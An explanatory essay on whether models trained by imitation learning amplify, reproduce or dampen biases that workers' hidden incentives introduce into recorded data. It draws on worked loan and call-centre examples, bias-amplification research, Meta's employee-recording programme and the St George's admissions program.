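# Whether Models That Imitate Human Workers Amplify the Workers' Unstated Incentives

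## How workers' incentives enter the data that models imitate

Imitation learning means training a model to act as people acted in recorded examples of a task. Companies use it to build software that answers customers, writes code or operates a computer. Many of the people in the recordings were at work, where people respond to pay, targets, deadlines and the risk of blame. These pressures may lead them to hurry, play safe or choose whatever counts towards a bonus. Does a model that learns from their work show these tendencies more strongly than they did?

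A company that records skilled workers to train a model wants the model to learn their skills. The model may also learn habits the workers formed in response to the previous year's bonus scheme, even though it can't earn a bonus.

### How a model learns from recorded work

Models that imitate workers learn from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a person doing a task. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes a demonstration as a sequence of pairs, each containing a situation (the "state") and the action the person took in it. Santana is writing about robots and virtual characters, which a person steers by joystick while software logs each command, but office work fits the same format. For a customer-support agent, the state might be the conversation so far and the customer's account details, and the action might be the next reply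 or the click that closes the ticket.

Behavioural cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning. The model learns to predict the person's action from the recorded situation, and once it is in use it takes the action it predicts. Where the worker chooses from a fixed set of actions, training looks for the model that makes the recorded choices most probable:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln \pi(a_i \mid s_i, \theta)$$

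Here $M$ is the number of recorded pairs, $s_i$ is the situation in pair $i$, and $a_i$ is the action the worker took. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i, \theta)$ is the probability the model gives to the recorded action in that situation. The natural logarithm, $\ln$, turns a product of many probabilities into a sum, which computers handle more reliably, and $\arg\max$ selects the parameters $\theta^*$ that make the sum as large as possible. The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the recorded action's probability, so it is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. Training reduces these losses by adjusting the parameters a little at a time, over small batches of pairs. Language models learn from text by the same objective, with the preceding text as the situation and the next fragment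 of a word as the action.

The formula has no term for whether the action was good. Santana notes that behavioural cloning assumes an expert who acts optimally, but warns that human demonstrators often overshoot turns, hesitate and move jerkily, so even a perfect copy of them performs worse than they intended. Those are mostly slips, which vary from person to person. An incentive can push a whole workforce in the same direction, so its effects are harder to average out with a large dataset.

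### Judgement, incentive effect and noise

Take an action that comes as an amount, such as the minutes an agent spends on a support call. A simple model of it is

$$a = j(s) + e(s) + n$$

where $j(s)$ is the time that the worker's judgement of the task calls for in situation $s$. The term $e(s)$ is the incentive effect, meaning the difference between what workers did and what they would have done without the incentive. The last term, $n$, is noise: variation between or within workers that follows no shared direction.

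In a call centre where managers time every call, an agent watching the timer might aim to handle a billing problem in seven minutes when it needs nine. If the agent loses half a minute looking for a form, the log shows seven and a half. Over thousands of similar calls, such small delays and savings cancel out, the average settles near seven minutes, and a model fitted to the log will predict seven. But agents who had no timer and thought seven minutes was enough would have produced the same log. More recordings would make the estimate of seven more precise without bringing it any closer to nine.

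The timer in this example is a tacit incentive, meaning a reward or penalty that shaped the worker's behaviour but is missing from the demonstration. Other jobs have tacit incentives too. When a doctor orders a scan for a patient with a headache, the doctor may have suspected a bleed or may have worried about being sued, as a colleague had been, but the chart contains only the symptoms and the order. Similarly, a rater who earns a fixed sum per item might pick the longer of two chatbot answers because checking the facts would take ten more minutes for no extra pay. The dataset would record the rater's preference for the longer answer without the reason for it.

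Santana considers it convenient that recording a person at the controls yields usable pairs without access to the person's internal decision-making. That is true for a robot arm, but where incentives are at work, the recordings lack the information needed to separate $j$ from $e$.

Incentives and judgement are also harder to separate in a real person than in theory. A doctor who has ordered cautious scans for twenty years may sincerely believe that each one is necessary, and by then the fear of lawsuits has become part of the doctor's judgement. The definition of the incentive effect therefore compares two states of the world and does not depend on motives. Sometimes an unwritten incentive is also visible in the record. If the agent's screen displays a running clock, and calls tend to end as it nears seven minutes, a model can learn to end calls based on the clock.

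### Two baselines for amplification

A model amplifies a tendency when it shows that tendency more strongly than the people it was trained on, and inherits it when the tendency is equally strong in both. The comparison has to use the same cases. If a company sends only its hardest calls to the model, for example, a raw comparison with the staff will mostly reflect the difference in calls.

That definition uses what the workers did as its baseline. Another useful baseline is what they would have done without the incentive. Suppose timed agents end 50% of difficult calls before solving the problem, but would end only 20% of them early without the timer. The incentive effect is 30 percentage points. Four imaginary models, tested on the same calls, would compare as follows.

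| Calls the model ends early | Compared with what agents did | Compared with agents without a timer | Share of the incentive effect present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 15 points higher (amplification) | 45 points higher | 150% |
| 50% | equal (inheritance) | 30 points higher | 100% |
| 35% | 15 points lower | 15 points higher | 50% |
| 20% | 30 points lower | equal | 0% |

The model at 35% is the most likely to mislead. Its owner could truthfully say that it abandons fewer customers than the staff did, yet half of the timer's effect remains even though nobody is timing the model.

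The 65% model's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. The model may end calls early because it cannot solve the problems, in which case the timer did not cause the extra 15 points. Testing this would require two models, one trained on calls by timed agents and one on calls by comparable untimed agents. The difference between the two models, divided by the difference between the two groups of agents, would give the share of the incentive's effect that passed to the model. Few studies come close to this design, partly because there is often no comparable workplace without the incentive.

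### Rates, gaps and reach

"Stronger" can mean that an action occurs more often, that the gap between the groups of people it affects is larger, or that a single policy decides more cases. One of these can increase while another decreases.

Suppose agents cut off 30% of callers who speak the language fluently and 40% of those who do not, and a model trained on their calls cuts off 20% and 35%. With equal numbers of callers in each group, the overall rate falls from 35% to 27.5%, but the gap between the groups grows from 10 percentage points to 15. A researcher could correctly report an improvement based on the overall rate or amplification based on the gap.

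A model's reach is separate from the strength of the tendency it copies. In a call centre with two hundred agents, some ignore the timer, so a customer who gets cut off on Monday may find a patient agent on Tuesday. If one model replaces those agents and cuts off the same share of calls, but always the same kinds of call, a customer with an awkward billing problem gets cut off on both days. If the company then gives the model ten times as many calls, ten times as many customers get cut off, though the tendency is no stronger. Scale and uniformity have increased the harm. Calling that amplification would hide that correcting how often the model cuts off calls and limiting its reach are different remedies.

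Most of the relevant studies measure any systematic bias, whatever its cause. Incentives are one possible cause, along with stereotypes, habit, poor training and missing information. A hiring model that favours graduates of a few universities may be reproducing the recruiters' taste or their fear of blame if an unusual hire goes wrong. Evidence that the model exaggerates the recruiters' bias does not show what caused that bias. Other research has examined how incentives change workers' decisions, including the effects of pay on loan officers and of targets on police. Connecting the two kinds of evidence requires inferring that models learn a bias caused by incentives much as they learn any other bias. This is plausible for behavioural cloning, since the training objective contains only situations and actions. It is less certain where the incentive varied between workers or left traces in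 the record that a stereotype would not.

### Meta's recordings of its employees

In 2026 Meta began to collect demonstrations of office work from its own staff. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the company was installing software on its US employees' work computers. The software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a set list of work apps and websites. Meta wanted the data to train agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. A spokesperson said the company's models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, targeted basic skills that the models lacked, such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into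 AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), which draws on reporting by Business Insider.

These recordings suit behavioural cloning because they pair a situation, shown in the screenshot, with an action, the click or keystroke. But a screenshot of a spreadsheet doesn't show that the worker has a performance review next week or expects to lose their job. According to the timeline in Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), Meta announced on 23 April, two days after the recording began, that it would cut about a tenth of its workforce, and it made the cuts on 20 May. An employee who fears dismissal has reasons to look busy, finish easy tasks first and avoid risky ones, and this behaviour would be recorded as ordinary clicks. None of the reporting measures whether employees did work differently, so an incentive effect in Meta's data is only a possibility.

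The effect is presumably tiny when a model learns to use dropdown menus, since few bonus schemes change how anyone opens a menu. It would matter more for an agent that takes over whole tasks, because such an agent also learns from workers which job to do first, how much to check and when to stop. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had broad learning in mind. In leaked audio of a company meeting, quoted in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, he told staff that "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average considerably more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce such data. His argument is about skill, but intelligent people also respond to incentives, and may do so more effectively than others.

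Meta at first gave employees no way to opt out of the tracking. In June it let them pause it for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks, Business Standard reports, and it later widened the exemptions. Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, explained the wider exemptions in an interview by saying that the programme was gathering too much of the same thing and that variety matters far more to a model than volume, according to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*. Variety also matters for studying incentives. Ten thousand more hours from people under one review system would not help a researcher estimate that system's effect, because the incentive never varies. Recordings from teams with different targets would at least allow a comparison.

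The programme ran for about two months. More than 1,600 employees had signed a petition against it by June, when an internal security notice disclosed that anyone in the company could access its data in 45,000 tables. WIRED reported that the exposed material included private conversations and "people and performance data". Some information about how Meta judged its staff may therefore have been stored near the recordings, though none of the reports describes Meta combining the two for training. Meta suspended the programme on 22 June. It was still suspended in September, and the company indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed.

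Accounts conflict on whether the recordings trained any model, so Token Runner declined to make a claim either way. Meta has not explained how it used the data, according to Business Standard. Bosworth told his interviewer that a researcher "working downstream with that data" had put it, in a transformed state, where it did not belong. So somebody had begun to process the recordings, but this does not show that a model learned from them. Meta's statement that data from its Applied AI Engineering unit helped train a model it released in July may have added to the confusion. TechSpot describes that unit's work as creating software-engineering problems for training, which is different from logging clicks. The episode is good evidence that a large company wanted recordings of everyday work badly enough to override its staff's objections for a while, but it provides no evidence on what a model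 does with the incentives reflected in them.

Roytburg mentions a January 2026 report that OpenAI, like Meta, was seeking such material by asking contractors, through the data firm Handshake AI, to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from their previous jobs. Those files were produced under other employers' targets and deadlines, which OpenAI may know nothing about. Doctors, lawyers and bankers also write tasks and grade answers for AI companies directly, typically for $20 to $200 an hour, according to 60 Minutes figures that Token Runner cites. Graders paid by the hour have less reason to rush than those paid per item, but a finished grade doesn't show how the grader was paid.

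Whether training amplifies, preserves or weakens a bias that workers' incentives introduce into the data is disputed, and there are serious arguments for each answer. A model that always takes the most likely action may amplify the bias, because it does every time what most workers did only most of the time. The model may instead reproduce the bias at its original strength, because the training objective pulls its predictions towards the frequencies in the data. Or it may show less bias than the workers did, because learning from many people at once can cancel out their separate lapses and dilute an incentive that affected only some of them.

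## The case that copies go further than the people they learned from

A behavioural-cloning model assigns a probability to each action a worker might have taken. The software can then either sample an action at random in proportion to those probabilities or always select the most likely one. Engineers choose this decision rule separately from the training, and the case for amplification rests largely on it. If an incentive leads most workers to choose one action, a model that always selects the most likely action will select it more consistently than the workers did.

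### A hundred identical loan files

Suppose a bank's loan officers face 100 borderline applications with the same recorded income, debts and repayment history. On a flat salary, the officers approve 45 of them. The bank then introduces volume pay, a bonus for each loan granted, and the officers approve 60 of the same applications, so the incentive effect is 15 extra approvals.

The bank now trains a model on the decisions from the bonus period. Nothing in the record distinguishes one file from another, so the model can do no better than learn a 60% approval probability for every file. A copy that samples from that probability will approve about 60 of the 100 files, reproducing the officers' tendency at its original strength. A copy that always takes the most likely action will approve all 100. If the bank had trained this second kind of copy on the salaried officers, it would have learned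 a probability of 45% and approved none. Volume pay therefore changes this copy's decisions on all 100 files, after changing the officers' decisions on only 15.

A bank could easily end up with the likeliest-action rule without meaning to exaggerate anything. Suppose it scores each copy by how often the copy agrees with an officer's actual decision. The likeliest-action copy always approves, so it agrees 60% of the time. The sampling copy agrees when it and the officer both approve or both refuse, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. The likeliest-action copy scores higher, even though it approves 40 more of the 100 files than the officers did and the sampling copy gets the total about right.

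Real files differ in their chance of approval, which weakens the effect. A likeliest-action copy changes its answer only on files where the bonus lifted that chance from below 50% to above it. If the chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the bonus adds 15 percentage points to each, up to a maximum of 100%, the officers approve about 14 more files in every hundred. The copy approves 15 more, the files that started between 35% and 50%, so there is hardly any amplification. Large amplification requires many files with chances near 50%, which is a fair description of borderline cases but probably not of a bank's whole caseload.

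### Temperature, and habits that fall short of a majority

Many models, including language models, have a temperature setting that covers the ground between sampling and always taking the likeliest action. For a choice between two actions, a model that has learned probability $p$ for one of them takes it at temperature $T$ with probability

$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this equals $p$. A lower temperature raises both probabilities to a higher power, which shrinks the smaller one faster. With $p = 0.6$ and $T = 0.5$, the formula squares 0.6 and 0.4 and gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. The table applies the formula to 100 identical files, for officers who approve 30, 45 or 60 of them.

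| Temperature of the copy | Officers approve 30 | Officers approve 45 | Officers approve 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sampling) | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 40 | 69 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 27 | 88 |
| Close to 0 (likeliest action) | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Volume pay raises the officers' approvals from 45 to 60. Its effect on the copy grows as the temperature falls, from 15 files to 29, then to more than 60, and finally to all 100.

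Now suppose the officers were stricter to begin with, and the same bonus raises their approvals from 30 to 45. At temperatures of 0.5 and 0.2, the copy still exaggerates the bonus's effect, approving about 25 more files instead of 15. But the copy that always takes the likeliest action refuses every file whether or not the officers earned a bonus, so an auditor who tested it might conclude that volume pay had not affected it. If a slightly larger bonus had brought the officers to 51 approvals, that copy would have approved every file.

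The rule exaggerates any tendency found in a majority of cases, whether or not an incentive caused it, and suppresses the rest. This is also why engineers lower the temperature to remove rare errors. An incentive that changes what most workers do, such as a target that nearly everyone is chasing, is therefore more likely to be amplified than one that tempts a few.

### Fifty people and 5,000 arrays of faces

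The cleanest comparison of a copy with the people it learned from is a psychology experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). Fifty participants each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The researchers knew the right answers because they had made the faces by blending sad and happy photographs of the same person in 50 steps. Exactly half of the arrays were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" for 53% of all arrays, a small, statistically significant bias.

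The researchers then trained a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier, on all 5,000 judgements and tested it on 300 new arrays, again half of them sadder. It classified 65% as more sad, a bias of 15 percentage points, compared with 3 for the people it learned from. Networks with other designs gave similar results.

The study also tested whether people would amplify the lean. Another 50 participants saw 100 arrays with the original group's answers, then judged ten new arrays on their own. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not a significant rise over 53% (P = 0.43). The confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 6, so people may have amplified the lean slightly, but far less than the network did. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because these people came with a lifetime of looking at faces and probably with the same small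 lean, while the network had only the 5,000 judgements.

To find the cause, Glickman and Sharot retrained the network on other sets of labels.

| Labels used for training | Labels that match the true answer | Lean towards "more sad" in the labels | Lean in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| True answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
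| The participants' judgements | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels with a slight lean | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The bottom row shows the same effect as the loan example. When labels are random, nothing in the picture helps to predict them, so the network's best guess for every array is whichever label is slightly more common. Here that label was "more sad", so the network gave that answer every time. When the labels are nearly clean, the network can predict them from the picture, and the lean toward one label has little effect. The participants' judgements fell between these extremes because people who see 12 faces for half a second often make inconsistent mistakes.

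This suggests that a copy of office workers would exaggerate an incentive most in cases where the recorded details don't largely determine what the workers do. If a rule says to refuse anyone below a certain income, the copy can't amplify the effect of a bonus much. But if similar-looking files get different answers from different officers, or from the same officer on different days, a small incentive that the officers share can decide the copy's answer. Noise and the incentive's effect are separate terms in the simple model of a worker's action, but when the copy always chooses the most likely action, the amount of noise affects how strongly the incentive influences its answers.

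A company that tested only for accuracy might not notice that a model was more biased than the workers it learned from. The network trained on the participants' judgements was five times as biased as they were, but it gave the true answer for 66% of arrays, compared with 63% for the participants.

The participants also corrected themselves over time, answering "more sad" for 57% of arrays in the first block of trials and 52% after that. A trained network stays the same until someone retrains it, and it can also influence the people who use it. When new participants saw the network's answer after giving their own, the share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% to 61% over six blocks. That share did not change significantly among participants who saw other people's answers.

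However, nobody had paid the participants to see sadness, and their bonuses depended on performance. The experiment measures with unusual precision how a bias changes when a model copies people, but that bias didn't come from incentives. Applying the result to workers paid by volume therefore still relies on the inference that a model learns a bias caused by pay the same way it learns any other.

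### Why even the best possible classifier can amplify

One might suspect that the network was simply a poor learner. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, showed that a perfect one can do the same. They considered a classifier that makes as few mistakes as anyone could make with the available information, and asked how often it gives the commoner answer compared with how often that answer is correct. The excess is

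$$B = 1 - p - (1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\beta + \tfrac{D}{2}\right) - p\,\Phi\!\left(\beta - \tfrac{D}{2}\right), \qquad \beta = -\frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the share of cases where the more common answer is right, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The important quantity is $D$, the distance between the average cases of the two classes, relative to the spread within each class. When $D$ is small, the classes overlap and are hard to tell apart. The formula assumes that the features follow bell curves with the same spread in both classes and vary independently within each class.

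If officers approve 60% of files, and the average approved file differs from the average refused one by a distance $D$, the optimal classifier approves 62% when $D = 2$, 68% when $D = 1$ and 80% when $D = 0.5$. As $D$ shrinks to zero, the two groups become identical and the figure rises to 100%. The amplification is stronger when the original split is more lopsided. In an example from Leino and colleagues, where the more common answer is right three-quarters of the time and $D$ is 0.5, the classifier almost always gives that answer. When the split is even, there is no amplification at any distance.

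The same pattern appeared in real data. In drug-consumption records, 78% of cases belonged to the more common class and the classes overlapped heavily ($D = 0.86$). A simple classifier over-predicted the more common class by 12 percentage points. On breast-cancer records, where the classes were well separated ($D = 1.81$), the over-prediction was 2 points.

Leino and colleagues call this part of the amplification unavoidable because any attempt to reduce it makes the classifier less accurate. That is true if accuracy means agreement with the labels, as they define it. In the loan example, the labels are the decisions of officers paid by loan volume. A bank that wants sound loans and regards the bonus as a mistake loses little when its model matches their decisions less often.

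Some of the amplification is avoidable even by their definition. Gradient descent, the usual way of training such models in small steps, gives too much weight to weak clues when examples are scarce. If most of the weak clues point to the same answer, the model over-predicts it, even where the two answers are equally common. Leino and colleagues removed weak clues from trained models, which often reduced over-prediction and improved accuracy. On a prostate dataset, over-prediction fell from 47 to 10 points and accuracy rose from 53% to 90%. A company with few recordings of a task may therefore be able to eliminate the exaggeration with more data or a better choice of inputs.

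### From cooking photographs to controlled experiments

The idea that models exaggerate their training data became widely known through work on photographs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to name the activity in a picture and who was doing it. The cook was a man in 33% of the training pictures of cooking, but in 16% of the model's predictions for new pictures.

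Cooking was an extreme case. Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 5 percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. Activities in which one gender made up more than 70% of the training examples tended to show more, about 7 points on average. In a separate test on objects that appear with people, the average was 3.6 points.

The model in these tests gave the highest-scoring description of each picture, so it followed the likeliest-action rule. Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the scores, without retraining the model, so that the predicted share of men for each activity across all the test pictures would be within 5 percentage points of the share in the training data. This cut the average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects and left accuracy almost unchanged. A large part of the problem could therefore be fixed at the point where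 the model picks its answer. The same correction in the bank would lower the copy's approvals from 100 to around 60, the number the officers approved under volume pay, but not to the 45 they approved on salary.

*Men Also Like Shopping* also supplied the field's early measure of amplification. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) pointed out that this measure mixed different kinds of amplification and ignored how common each group was, and proposed a replacement. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues used the replacement in experiments where they could set the bias themselves.

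The researchers randomly divided the classes of a standard image collection into "positive" and "negative" and trained networks to tell which group an image belonged to. They also inverted some of the images, a change that is easy for a network to detect and has nothing to do with what the picture shows. They inverted negative images more often than positive ones (80% versus 20% in one set-up), which made inversion an easy but unreliable clue. A network amplified the bias if its answers tracked inversion more closely than the true labels did.

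Networks trained on partly biased data consistently did so. How much depended on several conditions:

- **Capacity.** Amplification was lowest for networks of middling size. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks lean on inversion because they can't extract much else, while large ones can pick up both kinds of clue and use inversion to make their predictions more confident.
- **Overconfidence.** Among the larger networks, those whose stated confidence most exceeded their accuracy tended to amplify more. Among the smaller ones the relation ran the other way, so the overall link was weak.
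- **Amount of data.** More data reduced amplification beyond a certain point. Very small training sets also produced little, presumably because the networks had not picked up the bias in the first place.
- **Stage of training.** Networks amplified most in the early stages. The effect then declined as they learned to recognise the objects, and rose again slightly near the end.

The most important result for copies of workers is that amplification depended on how hard the misleading clue was to recognize. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, making inversion the thing to detect and the pictured object the misleading clue, the network's bias in the early stages was weaker than the bias in the data. They also laid one image over another and varied which was more visible. The networks dampened the bias when the misleading image was faint and amplified it when that image dominated.

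A call centre's running clock could serve the same role as the inversion. Reading a clock is much easier than judging whether a customer's problem has been solved, so a small or briefly trained copy might end calls by the clock more rigidly than the agents did. If the recordings contain no clock, or anything else that reveals the incentive, amplification can't happen this way. Hall and colleagues caution that they studied only image tasks with two possible answers, whereas an agent on a support call can respond in many more ways.

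### Later work on training and settings

*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) analyses how training itself can favour the majority when a small group in the data follows a different pattern. The total loss is the sum of the majority's and the minority's losses, and the majority's part dominates, so at first nearly every adjustment reduces the majority's loss. The model can then settle near a solution that ignores the minority, where the loss slopes so gently that training takes a long time to move away. In a test where about 3% of the images belonged to the minority, a network that had learned only the majority pattern needed another 469 passes through the full data to come close to a solution that took account of both. Its parameters differed from their starting values by only about 0.6% in overall size.

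Loan officers who ignore the bonus might be such a minority. A model could learn their behaviour only if something in the record identified them, such as a branch code or loan type. If the record has such a marker, a company that stops training early may get a model that copies only the officers who chase the bonus, even though the data included the others.

Longer training does not always prevent amplification. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, studied a mathematically simpler kind of model and found settings in which stopping early, or penalising large parameters, avoids amplification. They define amplification differently, as a larger gap in error between two groups when one model serves both than when each group has its own model. At a bank, that gap could widen while approval rates stayed the same. The two analyses are compatible,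 but a company cannot use either to decide how long to train without measuring the particular tendency it cares about.

A model's size is also hard to use as a guide to how much it will amplify a bias. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) examined image generators trained on photographs of faces, 58% of which were women's. The basic model almost reproduced the training proportions, whereas deeper models exaggerated them. A shallow model with nearly as many parameters as the deepest one behaved like the small shallow model, so the researchers attributed the exaggeration to the abstractness of what deeper models learn rather than to the number of parameters.

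*How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest recent support for the view that the final step, generating the output, matters. The researchers studied diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise from a random starting pattern in many small steps. They kept the trained model fixed and changed only the settings for generating images. One of these, guidance, controls how closely the image must fit the requested category. The images were less biased than the training data when guidance was weak and more biased when it was strong. In a test on the widely used image generator Stable Diffusion, changing only the number of noise-removal steps caused the share of men among pictures of "a lawyer" to vary from 94.9% to 98.7%.

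These results support the loan example but also complicate it. Adding fresh noise between steps increased the bias, although Roos and colleagues had expected more randomness during generation to bring out rarer images. This may be because most of the paths an image can take lead to the common type, so a random jump is likely to land on one of them. In the loan example, sampling preserves the officers' rate because the copy makes one random choice from the right probabilities, but the rate is not guaranteed to be preserved when a system reaches its output through many steps.

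Researchers have also reported amplification outside image recognition. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) analyses software that scores the work of students who are still learning English. It shows how these students' small share of the training data can make the gap in high scores between them and other students wider in the software's predictions than in the labels. For language models, *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) says that studies typically find exaggerated effects.

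### A dispute over what to compare with

Some reported amplification comes from a poor comparison. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared the share of women in Stable Diffusion's pictures of people in 62 occupations with the share in training images whose captions mentioned the same occupation. The gender balance in the generated pictures appeared to be 12.57 percentage points further from an even split, on average, than in the training images.

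But the researchers' requests never mentioned gender, while people who caption photographs often mention it when it is unexpected. Captions gave the gender for 68% of the training pictures of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics. For engineers, the apparent amplification disappears when the comparison is limited to training pictures whose captions left gender out. Women appeared in 10% of those pictures and 10% of the generated ones, compared with 25% of all the training pictures.

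Removing captions that mentioned gender reduced the average amplification to 8.66 points. Selecting captions that were also worded like the requests reduced it to 4.35. When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as requests, the model's pictures showed minimal amplification.

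## The case that copies only reproduce what they are shown

Stable Diffusion's apparent exaggeration nearly vanished when researchers gave it prompts taken from its training captions. Some scholars would expect much the same of models in general. They think a model reproduces the decisions it learned from, so they blame those decisions for faults in its output.

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), a law article on software that estimates whether a defendant will offend again, Mayson writes that "[a]ll prediction functions like a mirror." If police arrested Black people more often in the past, software trained on those arrests will predict more arrests of Black people. Rejecting the software would leave the predictions to judges, whose experience reflects the same past less clearly. Mayson accepts that algorithms can amplify inequality, but mainly blames the history behind the data.

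A model that copies a worker reflects that worker's decisions. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) argued that a model can thus inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers. They doubted that anyone could always clean the data first, and warned, in a passage quoted by the legal review site Jotwell, that data miners may "never be able to disentangle legitimate and proscribed criteria". Incentives pose a similar problem, since a support call may be short because the question was easy, because the worker was being timed, or both.

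### What the training objective rewards

For behavioural cloning, the mirror view has mathematical support. Suppose workers take an action with probability $p$ in some recorded situation, and the copy gives it probability $q$. Over many recordings, the copy's average loss is

$$L(q) = -p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve is zero where $p/q = (1-p)/(1-q)$, which happens only at $q = p$. If loan officers approve 60% of a certain kind of file, a copy that learns 60% has an average loss of 0.673. A copy that learns 50% has a loss of 0.693, and one that learns 90% has a loss of 0.984. Training therefore penalises a copy for exaggerating the officers' tendency as well as for understating it. With more than two actions, the excess over the lowest possible loss is

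$$\sum_a p(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{p(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

and this is zero only when the copy's probabilities, $\pi$, equal the workers' probabilities for every action.

A copy can reproduce the effect of an incentive that isn't in the record. If half the officers earn a bonus and approve 60% of these files, while the other half earn a salary and approve 45%, a copy that can't tell the two groups apart will learn to approve 52.5%. It reproduces the average behaviour of the workforce, including the average effect of the workers' incentives.

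The argument extends to longer tasks, such as a whole support call. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves a limit on how far the probabilities of the copy's action sequences can differ from the expert's when the copy is trained with this loss. Doubling the number of recordings halves the limit. The proof assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the expert's behaviour, and it holds whether or not the expert behaved well.

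Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, examined what this means when the recorded expert sometimes departs from the behaviour the developer wants. At each step, their expert follows the desired policy $\pi^*$ with probability $1-\eta$ and another pattern, $\nu$, with probability $\eta$:

$$\pi^*_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu$$

They call the second pattern noise, but it may lean in one direction, as an incentive does. For example, it could be a support agent's habit of obeying the timer at one step in five. More recordings bring an ordinary clone closer to the mixture, $\pi^*_\eta$, rather than to $\pi^*$.

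Recovering $\pi^*$ from recordings alone is hard even for a developer who knows $\eta$ and $\nu$ exactly. Sriraman and colleagues proved that the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. With $\eta = 0.2$, their bound is about 87 times higher for a 30-step task than for a 10-step one. In roughly 11% of the 10-step recordings, the agent would never obey the timer, compared with 0.1% of the 30-step recordings. A company whose recordings omit the timer is in a worse position because it knows neither $\eta$ nor $\nu$.

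### Data, calibration and sampling

A copy reproduces the workers' rates only if it has enough data, its probabilities are calibrated and it samples its actions.

The need for data is clearest in a copy that works as a lookup table. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) explains that such a copy uses the recorded frequencies in situations it has seen and gives every action the same probability in all others. If it could only approve or reject loans, it would approve half of any new kind of loan file, whatever the officers' bonus. Most modern models instead generalise from similar files, so they may carry the bonus's effect over to cases that no officer on a bonus handled.

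A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed rates. For example, officers should have approved about 70% of the files to which it gives a 70% chance of approval. The training objective favours calibration, but a real network can end up overconfident. If it predicts 90% where officers approve 75%, it will exaggerate their tendency even when it samples its decisions from the predicted probabilities.

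A copy can be calibrated across all files without being calibrated within each group. Suppose officers approve 60% of files at one branch and 40% at another branch of the same size. A copy that predicts 50% for every file has the right overall rate but misses the difference between the branches. To find out whether a copy inherited an incentive's effect, a company should therefore check calibration separately for the kinds of case the incentive affected.

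Of the conditions, organisations are least likely to accept sampling, because it gives identical applicants different answers at random, which would be hard to defend in lending or admissions. An organisation with a fixed number of places can instead rank applicants by score and accept from the top. This keeps the total number of acceptances the same but can still change the gap between groups.

### The admissions program at St George's

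The classic example of a copy that people defended as only reproducing what it was shown comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s the school rejected about three-quarters of its applicants on their written applications alone. It made offers to about 70% of those it interviewed, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, so the first screening mattered a great deal.

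Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, wrote a program to do this screening, hoping to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how he and his colleagues made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results matched the panel's gradings by 90% to 95%. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

The national application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. Franglen assured a committee reviewing the program that these rules came from data on past admissions and would have only a marginal effect.

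Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the program by chance in November 1986 while a junior administrator, William Evans, was using it. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) describes asking Evans to change one applicant's recorded sex and race. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties. Evans had raised the problem in 1984, but his manager had told him to keep it confidential. When Collier confronted Franglen, Franglen replied that it "used to be worse."

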